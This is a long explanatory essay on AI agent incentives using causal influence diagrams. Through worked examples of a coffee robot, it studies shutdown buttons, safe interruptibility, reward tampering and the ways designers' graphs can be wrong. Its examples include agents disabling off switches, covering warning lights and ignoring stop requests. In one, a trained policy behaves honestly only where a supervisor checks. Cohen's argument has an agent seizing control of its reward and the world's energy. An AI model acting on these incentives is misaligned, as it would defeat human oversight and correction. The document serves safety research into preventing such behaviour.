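Sometimes a robot lacks knowledge about something without believing it to be either true or false. For example, a robot that has never disabled the button may have records showing that leaving it alone earns 0.80 on average, but no data on disabling it. If the robot thinks it would still stop with probability q after disabling the button, then it expects to earn 1 − q − 0.05 = 0.95 − q by disabling it, which is more than 0.80 whenever q is below 0.15.

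The training data do not determine q. A robot that assumes its actions make no difference will set q to 0.2 and leave the button alone. A robot that has read the wiring manual will set q to 0 and disable the button at the first opportunity. The two have behaved identically so far, so inspecting the logs will not distinguish them.

If a robot only keeps averages, its estimate for an action it hasn't tried is the starting value the programmer set. If every action starts at 0, the robot never touches the button unless something makes it explore. Programmers sometimes use a starting value of 1 to encourage exploration. In that case, the estimate for leaving the button alone falls to 0.80 while the estimate for touching it stays at 1, so the robot touches it. This earns 0.95, which is more than 0.80, so the robot keeps doing it.

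### The learning algorithm decides which interruptions count

So far, luck has determined which model each robot ended up with, but designers can influence this through their choice of learning algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, the operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions as part of the task, going outside is worth about 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors, which the operator never meant to teach it.

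Orseau and Armstrong propose to treat an interruption as a policy that the operator temporarily imposes on the robot, rather than as something that happens in the robot's environment. The robot should then learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has this property if the interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks this property but can gain it with a simple modification.

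Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the idea to any situation in which the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy chose. They start from a Markov decision process, where the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. They then add a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the state and the agent's policy. This function can represent interruptions, safety constraints and damaged motors. Their influence diagrams describe the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, which they note may differ from the structure that produced the data.

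An agent could get around an override in two ways. It could steer towards states where overrides constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt call this tendency an adversarial state incentive. It could also choose its present action, or its whole policy, to avoid triggering the override, a tendency they call an adversarial policy incentive.

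To see how algorithms differ, split the coffee delivery into two steps. In the lobby, the robot can disable the button at a cost of 0.05. In the corridor, it can walk on and deliver the coffee, earning 1, or stand still and earn 0. If the button works, the operator forces it to stand still 20% of the time. Several algorithms estimate what an action is worth by adding its immediate reward to the value of the state it leads to, so everything turns on the value they give the corridor. (The figures ignore discounting, the practice of counting later rewards for less.)

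- Q-learning values a state by the best action available there. Walking on is worth 1, so the corridor is worth 1 however often the operator intervenes. Leaving the button alone is then worth 1 against 0.95, and the robot leaves it alone.
- Virtual Sarsa values a state by the action that the robot's own policy picks there, whether or not that action happens. Once the policy picks the best action, the result is the same as for Q-learning.
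- Empirical Sarsa values a state by the action that the robot in fact carries out. The corridor is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so the robot disables the button for 0.95.
- Evolution strategies keep no such estimates. They try out variations of the whole policy and move towards the ones that collect more reward, which here means disabling the button.

The Q-learning robot experiences every interruption, but its estimate doesn't change. It expects 1 and collects 0.80 for as long as it works, and a designer who can read its estimates can see the gap. Its error differs from the missing-arrow robot's, which a few days of experience with a disabled button would correct.

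Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody overrode the agent. The proofs cover agents that keep a separate estimate for each state and action and keep trying every action in every state forever. A supervisor who always blocks the same action breaks that second condition. Empirical Sarsa's equations may have no solution. When a solution exists, the agent allows for overrides at later steps but ignores them at the current one, so it has only the adversarial state incentive. Evolution strategies have both incentives, because the total reward reflects all the effects of the overrides.

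Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both ignore overrides, but only Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the value of one policy while following another. This rules out an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, that Q-learning ignores overrides because it is off-policy.

Langlois and Everitt test this in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. The average rewards below follow from these payoffs.

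| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs gave these policies. An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average 1.8. The evolved policy does better by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. Nothing in the algorithm represents a supervisor, and the policy needn't represent one either. Policies that happened to be honest in simulation and dishonest in reality earned more reward, which is the same effect as in the averaging robot example. Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here, even though they earn the least, because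 the supervisor catches them every time and the flaw in the reward function becomes obvious.

They also ran the algorithms in two grid worlds by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent can disable an off switch on its way to a goal. In the other, which they simplified to make learning easier, it can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An agent that doesn't account for the operator's interference also doesn't, by default, account for the whisky's effect on its actions.

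None of this requires the agent to observe the override before it acts, because the training process responds to the overrides and shapes the agent's policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes this explicit by redrawing the diagram with a separate variable for the action after any override. The decision affects the next state only through this variable and cannot depend on it.

The Alignment Forum's summary post *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* describes agents that ignore overrides as corrigible, meaning that they don't resist correction. This is true of the Q-learning robot, but only if the log records the action that happened, which is "stand still" when the operator stops the robot in the corridor. If the log instead records the action the robot picked, "walk on", followed by no delivery, the robot learns from the interruption as if walking on had failed by chance.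 Walking on is then worth 0.80 on average, the corridor is worth 0.80, and the same Q-learning algorithm disables the button. Langlois and Everitt suggest logging the picked action as a remedy for the whisky, so that the agent learns to avoid it. An engineer who logged every kind of override this way for consistency would remove the robot's indifference to the button without changing the algorithm.

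### Reward as a state of the world or as a signal

A reward also reaches the agent through hardware, which the agent's model may or may not include. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) says that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain power so that it can intervene in its own reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops the point by asking what such an agent would come to believe about the source of its reward. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter summarise it in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation.

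They imagine a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The box removes the usual worry that the designer has chosen a bad measure. There is still a problem, because two models explain everything the agent has experienced:

- In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box.
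- In the proximal model, reward equals the number that the camera sees.

If nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, the distal and proximal models both fit the past perfectly, but they predict different outcomes if the agent holds a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens. In the designer's graph, arrows run from the box to the camera to the reward, and another runs from the agent's decision to the camera. The proximal model includes the path from the agent's decision through the camera to the reward. An agent with only the distal model lacks that path, so it works on improving the world. Similarly, the training data for Bellot and colleagues' medical AI could not determine what would happen under an intervention that had never taken place.

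The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen lists in the interview:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell the two apart are cheap.
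5. With a rich enough set of actions, it is possible for the agent to take control of the provision of its reward, if necessary by taking over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it can win.

Under the first four, the agent runs the experiment. The reward physically arrives through the camera, so the agent can only receive the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

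The coffee robot shows what "cheap" means here. Suppose a sensor on the desk detects the weight of a cup and sends the robot its reward. The robot could test the sensor by putting a stone on it. If reward follows the coffee, the robot earns nothing that day instead of 0.95. If reward follows the signal, it can earn 1 every day from then on. A robot that thinks the two models are equally likely should try the stone if it expects to work for more than 19 days. It could also wait for a day when nobody has ordered coffee and try the stone then, without giving up any reward. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find experiments like these, so he thinks the fourth assumption very likely holds.

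Only the step from tampering to catastrophe requires the last two assumptions. An agent that wants the camera to see a "1" forever can always use more energy to guard against accidents, asteroids and people who might switch it off. The Conversation describes the agent as competing with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. An analyst who doubts that conclusion can still accept the first four assumptions and the resulting prediction that the agent will learn about the camera.

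The third of those four is probably the weakest. Cohen himself says it fails for an agent that only plays chess, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler model than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates a chess game and rewards me when it registers a win". An agent that considers the second model extremely unlikely has no reason to test it, and would hardly know how to, since it can only move chess pieces. Cohen expects the difference in complexity to shrink for an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras, because one more camera adds little to its model.

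His interviewers suggest training the bias into the agent by occasionally holding paper in front of the camera and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model can accommodate this by becoming "reward equals what the camera sees, unless somebody has marked it as void", which is only a little more complicated. He would like people to investigate whether enough such complications could make an agent drop the proximal model.

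Another objection is that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward, as Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A later note restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm directly adjusts the policy to make rewarded actions more likely and does not give it a model of the environment to plan with. The training algorithm uses reward to update the policy, but the policy needn't contain a variable for reward, so an agent trained this way to fetch coffee may be trying only to fetch coffee.

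Cohen replies that much of the dispute is about words, since "the agent just wants to win at chess" and "the agent is certain that reward comes from winning at chess" predict the same behaviour. His more substantial reply concerns agents that must learn what is wanted of them as they act. He describes one that plays each of a series of new video games 50 times. To do well, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with what it observes. An agent like the one in CoinRun, which settles on running to the right when the data fit two goals equally well, would do badly in such a series. Cohen thinks this weakness limits how capable such an agent can become.

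The interviewers also bring up evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures who mostly care about other things. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that have never occurred, so he expects fewer mismatches between what it selects for and what the agent cares about.

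The argument is theoretical, and how far it applies depends on the type of agent. It is persuasive for an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world and is uncertain about the source of its reward. There is no particular reason to expect a policy that has learned habits by policy gradient to run the experiment with the paper, unless training has taught it to experiment. But such a policy could still end up tampering. Turner's essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and allows that it may contain no explicit representation of reward. If the coffee robot ever set something heavy on the sensor during training and was rewarded for it, the algorithm would make that action more likely even if the robot had no theory about sensors.

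### Whether ignorance keeps the button safe

When the robots left the button alone, they did so because the values they used to rank actions omitted the benefit of disabling it. Whether they had a variable for shutdown was a separate matter. The averaging robot had no such variable, but its averages still included the benefit. The Q-learning robot was interrupted repeatedly, and the benefit never entered its estimates. So searching for the variable is not enough. The designer also needs to know whether the robot has ever tried disabling the button, and what the algorithm did with the result.

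The missing-arrow robot's ignorance is the easiest to lose. The robot could learn about the wiring by accident, from somebody's explanation, or by running a test. Suppose it gives a 1% chance that disabling the button prevents shutdown. It could disable the button every day until it first stops. If disabling does nothing, the test lasts five days on average and the robot loses 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If disabling works, the robot gains 0.15 a day for as long as it runs. At a credence of 1%, the test is worth running if the robot expects to work for more than about 165 days. Cohen's argument about the camera therefore applies to the shutdown button as well, and a very small doubt is enough to prompt the test. Only a robot that gives the missing arrow no credence at all, or cannot represent it, will never run the test on purpose.

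Cohen's proposals for safer agents mostly work by removing the reason to run such a test. One is a myopic agent, which counts only near-term rewards. A coffee robot that looked 30 days ahead would not find the test above worthwhile, though Cohen warns that an agent with a one-hour horizon might still misbehave if it could break the clock that ends the hour. Another is a pessimistic agent, which judges every action by the worst of the models it finds plausible and asks a human mentor to act when all its options look bad. For a pessimistic coffee robot, the worst plausible result of disabling the button is 0.75, so it leaves the button alone even if it is fairly sure that disabling it would work. These agents can know about the button and still have no reason to disable it, which makes them less fragile than agents that have not yet found out about it.

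The Q-learning robot also stays indifferent as it gains experience, and Langlois and Everitt recommend deliberately using an algorithm's assumptions to "blind" an agent to parts of its environment. But the indifference depends on the training set-up, and it disappears if someone logs interruptions differently or adds a later round of training that selects whole policies by their total reward.

Ignorance of a variable is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a missing path in the objective model. If the robot has no way to affect shutdown, nothing it learns will give it one, but if it just hasn't noticed a way, the guarantee lasts only until it explores, is told about it, or has its algorithm changed by retraining. A designer who relies on the robot's ignorance has to repeat the check after each of these events.

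## Testing a conclusion against missing, extra and reversed arrows

A designer and an agent can agree on a list of variables and still disagree about what affects what. The missing-arrow robot had all the designer's variables and lacked only the arrow from disabling the button to shutdown. Designers make similar mistakes about the real environment. They overlook some arrows, draw others that don't exist, and sometimes mistake an effect for a cause. A reversed arrow counts as two mistakes, an extra arrow and a missing one.

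Nobody can be sure of every arrow in a causal graph, so it helps to know which mistakes would overturn a given conclusion. The conclusion that an agent has no reason to control a particular variable is fairly easy to protect against such mistakes, but a single extra arrow can overturn the conclusion that the agent will obey a particular button.

### Extra arrows between ordinary variables

Suppose a designer rules out an instrumental control incentive on a variable X because no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. The designer's graph contains every arrow of the true graph plus a few that don't exist, and none of the extra arrows is an information link. The conclusion is still correct, for the following reasons:

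1. Every arrow on a path in the true graph is also in the designer's graph, so the whole path is there too.
2. If the true graph had a path from the decision through X to utility, the designer's graph would therefore have it as well.
3. The designer's graph has no such path, so neither does the true graph.
4. Because the path test is sound, no functions or probabilities on the true graph can produce the incentive.

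The same result holds for response incentives and value of information, by another argument. An arrow from A to B only permits the function for B to use A, and a function can ignore an input, so the true functions also fit the over-full graph. The agent observes the same variables in both graphs, so it has the same policies to choose from. A sound test that rules out an incentive for every model on the over-full graph therefore rules it out for the true model too.

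Extra arrows cause false alarms. In the coffee robot example, a warning light comes on when the robot disables its button. If a cautious designer draws an arrow from the light to utility, the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the light, even if nobody cares about it.

Leaving out a real arrow is more dangerous. Suppose one customer in ten refuses coffee from a robot whose warning light is on. Disabling the button then earns 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is still better than 0.80. If the robot disabled the button but the light behaved as if it hadn't, the robot would earn 0.95. The robot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the light, and would have a reason to cover it if it could. A designer who left out the arrow from the light to utility would have wrongly ruled out this incentive.

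Most missing arrows do no such damage. A single missing arrow from A to B creates a new path from the decision to utility only if A is the decision or something it already influences, and B is utility or something that already influences utility. For example, an overlooked arrow from the press to the light wouldn't matter, because the robot doesn't influence the press. But several missing arrows can together form a path, so adding all the doubtful arrows at once is safer than trying them one at a time.

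Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, discuss a safety proposal that depends on two missing arrows. A question-answering system predicts next week's price of a stock and earns reward if it is right. People trade on its answers, so a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. A respected system could even bankrupt a company by predicting its bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong's remedy is to toss a coin for each question:

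- On heads, people read the answer, and the reward is 0 whatever happens.
- On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the true price and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

On heads there is no arrow from the world to the reward, and on tails there is none from the answer to the world, so neither graph contains the whole path from the answer through the world to the reward. The conclusion would not change if the designer had also drawn an unnecessary arrow from the question to the state of the world. But if a technician who maintains the logs reads the answers on tails and trades on them, this restores the arrow from the answer to the world in exactly the cases where the system can earn a reward.

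### Extra information links

Information links affect predictions about what the agent will respond to, and an extra link can be as misleading as a missing one. They don't affect the test for instrumental control, because an arrow into the decision cannot lie on a path that starts at the decision.

In one example, an agent's job is harmful with probability 0.3. An operator judges with 90% accuracy whether the job is harmful, and presses a stop button if she thinks it is. Her utility is 1 if the agent continues a harmless job, −1 if it continues a harmful one, and 0 if it stops. The agent has the same utility, so it would never knowingly continue a harmful job.

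If the agent sees only the press, it obeys. The operator presses on 34% of all jobs, made up of 27% that are harmful and 7% that are harmless, so continuing after a press would lose more than it gained. The jobs without a press are made up of 63% that are harmless and 3% that are harmful. The agent continues those and earns 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60.

Now suppose the agent also has its own estimate of harm, which is right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of the operator's. The agent mistakes this estimate for a direct observation of harm, so its subjective graph contains an information link from harm to its decision that the true graph lacks. It therefore believes it can learn nothing more from the button, ignores the press, and continues whenever its estimate is "harmless". It continues 49% of jobs correctly and 9% wrongly, and earns 0.40. It expected to earn 0.70, and continuing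 every job would also have earned 0.40.

When the agent observes only the press, the path from the press back to harm and on to utility is open, so the press is a requisite observation. If the agent also observes harm, that path is blocked and the press becomes nonrequisite. The graphical test then deletes the link from the press to the decision and rules out a response incentive on the press, whatever numbers are chosen. Adding the arrow from harm to the decision therefore removes a path, which adding an arrow between ordinary variables never does.

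The designer can make the same mistake by thinking that the agent can see the harm. The designer will then predict that the agent ignores the button, when in fact it relies on the button completely. The agent can't influence the press in any of these graphs, so the designer can be right that it won't tamper with the button and still be wrong about whether it will obey.

An agent that knows its estimate is only 70% accurate would weigh both signals:

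| Press | Agent's estimate | Harmless jobs | Harmful jobs | Contribution to utility if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Harmful | 2.1% | 18.9% | −0.168 |
| Yes | Harmless | 4.9% | 8.1% | −0.032 |
| No | Harmful | 18.9% | 2.1% | 0.168 |
| No | Harmless | 44.1% | 0.9% | 0.432 |

The agent's best policy is to continue exactly when nobody presses, whatever its own estimate is, and it gets 0.60 by doing so. With these numbers, the estimate does not improve the agent's result once it has seen whether anybody presses, although the graph admits value of information for the estimate.

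The agent can disobey without being certain of its estimate. If it believes the estimate is between about 79% and 95% accurate, it earns 0.57 by stopping only when both the press and the estimate indicate harm, so it continues after a press if the estimate is "harmless". Above about 95%, it ignores the press altogether. A designer who finds such a link in the agent's model must therefore also find out how much the agent trusts the estimate. One clue is that the estimate is "harmful" on 42% of jobs, although the agent believes that only 30% are harmful.

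A wrong probability can have the same effect even when every arrow is right. Suppose the agent has no estimate of its own and starts out believing that 5% of jobs are harmful. When the operator presses the button, the agent's probability that the job is harmful rises to only 32%, so it continues every job and earns 0.40. Any starting probability below 10% has this result. The agent ignores the button because of a mistaken belief about harm, which is the kind of mistake the button was meant to correct.

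Carey reports a weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system tries to help a human whose values it has to learn from her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a system has an incentive to follow the human's instructions if those instructions are optimal. Milli and colleagues found that it may ignore a less rational human. In his 2018 work on incorrigibility, Carey adds that the system may ignore instructions if it starts from an inaccurate prior, meaning wrong probabilities before it has observed anything. He points out in his thesis that instructions are then no longer able to correct important errors.

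### Obedience in shutdown games

If an agent obeys only because it finds the button informative, its obedience depends on its model. In his thesis, Carey looks for a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's model. He describes a family of diagrams called shutdown games, in which an AI system makes two decisions. The first can influence whether a human requests shutdown. The second, made after the request, influences whether the system shuts down, including any other agents it has created. The diagram shows the human's utility, so the analyst can ask whether a policy is good for her without knowing what the system maximises.

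Carey proves that the human's expected utility is at least 0 if three conditions hold:

- The system is obedient, meaning that it is certain to shut down if an intervention makes the human request it.
- The human is vigilant, meaning that she requests shutdown whenever she has reason to expect more utility from it than from letting the system continue.
- The system is cautious, meaning that shutting it down would give her an expected utility of at least 0.

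This holds because a vigilant human requests shutdown whenever she expects to be better off with the system shut down, and an obedient system complies. In every other situation, she expects the system's continued operation to be at least as good for her as shutdown. Overall, she therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution guarantees that constant shutdown would be worth at least 0 to her. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never ask it to stop.

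In the harm example, stopping always yields 0 and the operator presses the button when she should, so the only open question is whether the agent obeys. Carey defines obedience by an intervention on the request, so an observer can test it by pressing the button, without knowing the arrows or probabilities in the agent's model. But a few successful trials don't establish obedience, because the system has to shut down when asked in every situation, including ones in which nobody would normally ask.

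A system can also serve the human well without being obedient. In Carey's example, a chatbot talks to a user who is equally likely to value the conversation or dislike it. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she values it and −1 if she dislikes it, and ending it is worth 0. One policy lets her make her own request and follows it. Another manipulates her into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the reverse of what she requests. Both policies give her an expected utility of 0.5, but the second works only if the chatbot's assumptions about her are right. If her values changed so that she just wanted the chatbot to obey her, the second policy would give her −1, which is worse than shutdown.

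Causal indifference, a method that Carey attributes to Jessica Taylor, trains obedience more directly. The agent maximises the sum of its normal utility in a world where an intervention prevents a shutdown request and a special shutdown utility in a world where an intervention forces one. The agent gains nothing by influencing the request, and the request doesn't have to be informative for the agent to follow it.

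Suppose we take the agent that overrates its own estimate and train it with a penalty for continuing after a press. It now stops after every press and continues only if there is no press and its estimate is "harmless". It earns 0.43, not much more than 0.40, but it continues a harmful job only 0.9% of the time instead of 9%. The extra information link is still in its model and still makes it stop too many harmless jobs, but no longer makes it disobey.

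This solves only part of the problem. Carey's proof that causal indifference satisfies all three conditions assumes that an agent indifferent to the request will leave the human vigilant, but the objective doesn't reward the agent for telling her what she needs to know.

### Different arrows that fit the same data

One might hope to settle doubts about arrows by collecting data. But an appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that two diagrams can give exactly the same probabilities under every policy and still have different incentives. Carey's thesis supplies simple functions for the first pair of diagrams. The decision D is 0 or 1, and another variable W always copies it. The two models differ only in how utility U arises:

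- In the first model, U = W + D, so there are arrows to utility from both W and the decision.
- In the second model, U = 2 × D, so there is no arrow from W.

In both models, choosing 1 gives W = 1 and U = 2, and choosing 0 gives W = 0 and U = 0. No record of the agent's choices and their results could distinguish the models. But if the agent chose 1 and W stayed at 0, utility would be 1 in the first model and 2 in the second, so only the first has an instrumental control incentive on W. To find out which model is right, somebody has to change W without changing the decision.

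Everitt and colleagues note that some earlier work on influence diagrams uses a weaker notion of causality, under which both graphs are acceptable. An analyst who borrows a diagram from decision analysis may therefore get correct forecasts from it but draw wrong conclusions about the agent's incentives.

Their other pair differs by a reversed arrow. In the harm example, the true arrow runs from harm to the press. Suppose an agent's model reverses this arrow but keeps the same joint probabilities, so that pressing the button seems to cause harm. The agent still correctly predicts that 79% of jobs with a press and 5% of jobs without one are harmful.

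Suppose this agent can cover the button before it starts. In the true graph, covering the button doesn't affect the harm and only deprives the agent of information, so its best remaining policy is to continue every job, which yields 0.40. In the agent's graph, the decision to cover the button affects utility by way of the press and then the harm. The agent believes that a job on which nobody can press the button is harmful only about 5% of the time, so it expects about 0.91 from covering the button and 0.60 from obeying it. It therefore covers the button and gets 0.40, even though all its predictions had been right until it first did so.

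### A procedure for doubtful arrows

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper recommends repeating the analysis for several possible structures when the true one is uncertain, since each analysis is simple. The number of candidates grows quickly, however. Ten arrows that may or may not exist make 1,024 graphs. The argument about extra arrows makes most of these unnecessary for some conclusions, so an analyst could proceed as follows:

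1. Write down the conclusion and whether it needs candidates for the subjective graph, the objective graph or both.
2. Go through the pairs of variables, including those without an arrow, and mark every pair where an arrow may exist or where its direction is unclear.
3. To check that there is no instrumental control incentive on a variable, draw all the arrows that may exist and look for a path. Arrows of unclear direction need a separate graph for each direction, because drawing both would create a cycle. If no graph has a path, the conclusion holds for all the candidates.
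4. If there is a path, find the doubtful arrows on it. The path needs every one of them, so evidence against any one of them breaks it. The best evidence comes from an intervention, such as switching on the robot's warning light by hand and watching whether customers refuse the coffee.
5. To check whether the agent responds to a variable, analyse each possible set of information links separately. Include any links that the agent may wrongly believe it has.
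6. If some graph admits an incentive, put in plausible numbers and vary them.

How much work this testing takes depends on how many arrows are beyond doubt. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers know many arrows from their own choices. This is a good argument for arrows that exist, because whoever writes the reward function knows what it takes as input, and whoever installs the sensors knows what the agent receives.

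The argument is weaker for absent arrows, and a conclusion that an agent has no incentive depends on arrows being absent. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the example of *Super Mario World*, where certain sequences of moves can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. Although the programmers wrote the whole game, they would have drawn no arrow from the player's moves to the program. A designer can also miss an information link, as in the paper's example of a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

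The designer's knowledge also concerns the objective graph. A designer who built the 70% estimate knows that the agent can't see the harm, but the agent may still treat the estimate as if it showed the harm. It seems reasonable to treat an arrow as known if the designer put it there, and an arrow's absence as known if somebody enforces and checks it, as with the unread answers of the question-answering system. The other absent arrows on the list are still in doubt.

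Carey thinks the graphical tests are most useful when experts know the arrows but not the exact numbers. Nobody can apply the tests with too little causal knowledge, and when there is plenty of experimental data, it may be easier to calculate the safety property directly, without analyzing incentives. Some situations have no fixed graph because earlier events determine which variables can affect each other. He suggests that probability trees or game trees suit these better.

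### Training an agent on the designer's graph

An error in a diagram normally leads to a wrong prediction, but if the designer uses the diagram to compute the agent's training objective, the error can change the agent itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects of its actions that travel along permitted paths in the diagram. The aim is to protect "delicate" parts of the environment, such as a user's political beliefs, where a good reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm.

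To compute the objective, the designer marks the delicate variables in the graph, chooses a default action, and works out which values those variables would have after it. The designer then scores each possible action by the utility it would produce if the delicate variables kept those values and everything else responded to the action as usual.

For the coffee robot, we can mark shutdown as delicate and make leaving the button alone the default. Leaving it alone scores 0.80. Disabling it scores 0.75, the value of the nested counterfactual in the definition of the instrumental control incentive. So the robot leaves the button alone, even though disabling it would actually earn 0.95.

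Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating the default values by simulating a policy that people trust, using a rule for how the delicate variable normally develops, or freezing the variable at its present value. The recommender whose reward depends on clicks predicted from the user's original opinions uses freezing. Whatever the method, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive comes back.

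The first experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is a small simulation in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as fixed, takes the long path. If that agent acts randomly 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person by accident and then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the right behaviour in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate variable without causing them on purpose.

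The other experiment uses a simulated recommender by Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in the topics they see, and those who click on an article come back more often. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in preferences compared with ordinary training. None noticeably reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

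The preferences still changed, however. Even a recommender that picked articles at random shifted them somewhat, because users became more interested in whatever it showed them. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to change a delicate variable, but the agent may still change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the variable to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it much. They say that stability is hard to prove, and that several earlier proposals of the same kind relied on it without acknowledging this.

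The designer's graph also has to be right. Suppose the designer believes that the coffee robot can avoid shutdown only by talking the operator out of pressing the button. The designer marks the press as delicate and overlooks the arrow from disabling the button to shutdown. What happens next depends on how the designer computes the rest of the objective:

| Source of the remaining effects | Score for leaving the button alone | Score for disabling it | The robot's choice |
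|---|---|---|---|
| The real environment | 0.80 | 0.95 | Disables it |
| A simulator built from the designer's graph | 0.80 | 0.75 | Leaves it alone |

If the effects come from the real environment, the robot is rewarded for using the path that the designer missed. If they come from the simulator, the missing arrow protects the button, but only while the robot doesn't know about that path either. An extra arrow is less of a problem, because holding a variable at its default value doesn't change the scores if the robot could never have influenced that variable.

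Even with the right graph, the objective can be impossible to measure by experiment if the agent acts over more than one time step. An action can change an ordinary variable that later affects both utility and a delicate variable. To compute the objective, the designer needs the ordinary variable's changed value for its effect on utility and its default value for its effect on the delicate variable, but the variable can't have both values in the same run. A simulator can supply the missing values, but only if its functions are right. Otherwise, the designer needs further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues also say that it is hard to choose the variables and arrows in real settings, and to observe psychological states such as beliefs.

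Carey returns to these difficulties at the end of his thesis, where he asks why only a handful of practical experiments have used incentive concepts. A designer who uses a path-specific objective to stop a recommender from manipulating its users must know either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or how the users' preferences would develop without manipulation. In 2024, he wrote that most leading AI systems didn't use causal models and that data on users can be expensive.

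He also thinks future work should start from a safety problem, such as keeping control of a system, and use incentive concepts where they help. One of his reasons is that much of the behaviour that matters for safety depends on exactly how one variable responds to another, which a graph doesn't show. In the harm example, an agent that puts the accuracy of its own estimate at 70% obeys every press, while one that puts it at 80% overrides more than a third of them, even though both have the same graph.

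## Testing a conclusion against a coarser or finer set of variables

Comparing arrows works only when the two graphs have the same variables, and an agent that has learned its own model need not use the same variables as its designer. The designer of the coffee robot drew one variable for the press and one for the shutdown. The robot might have a single variable for everything that can go wrong with a delivery, or a separate one for each voltage in its motors.

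Four operations relate a fine set of variables to a coarse one. The table shows how each affects the test for instrumental control incentives. Here, "path" means a directed path from the decision to utility through the variable being tested.

| Operation | Change to the graph | If the new graph has no path | If the new graph has a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging nodes | One node replaces several and takes over their arrows | None of the merged variables had a path | The merging may have invented it |
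| Projection | A node disappears, and its causes get arrows to its effects | The remaining variable had no path | The remaining variable had a path |
| Deletion | A node disappears with all its arrows | There may have been one | The path is real |
| Merging values | The node keeps its arrows but has fewer values | The variable had no path | The path is real, but the numbers may be wrong |

Conclusions about what the agent will respond to are more fragile, because they also depend on what the agent observes.

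### Merging several variables into one

When an analyst merges A and B into one node, that node gets every arrow that ran between either of them and the other variables. The result is often called a cluster graph. Every directed path through A or B becomes a path through the merged node, so if no path leads from the decision through the merged node to utility, none did through A or B in the original graph.

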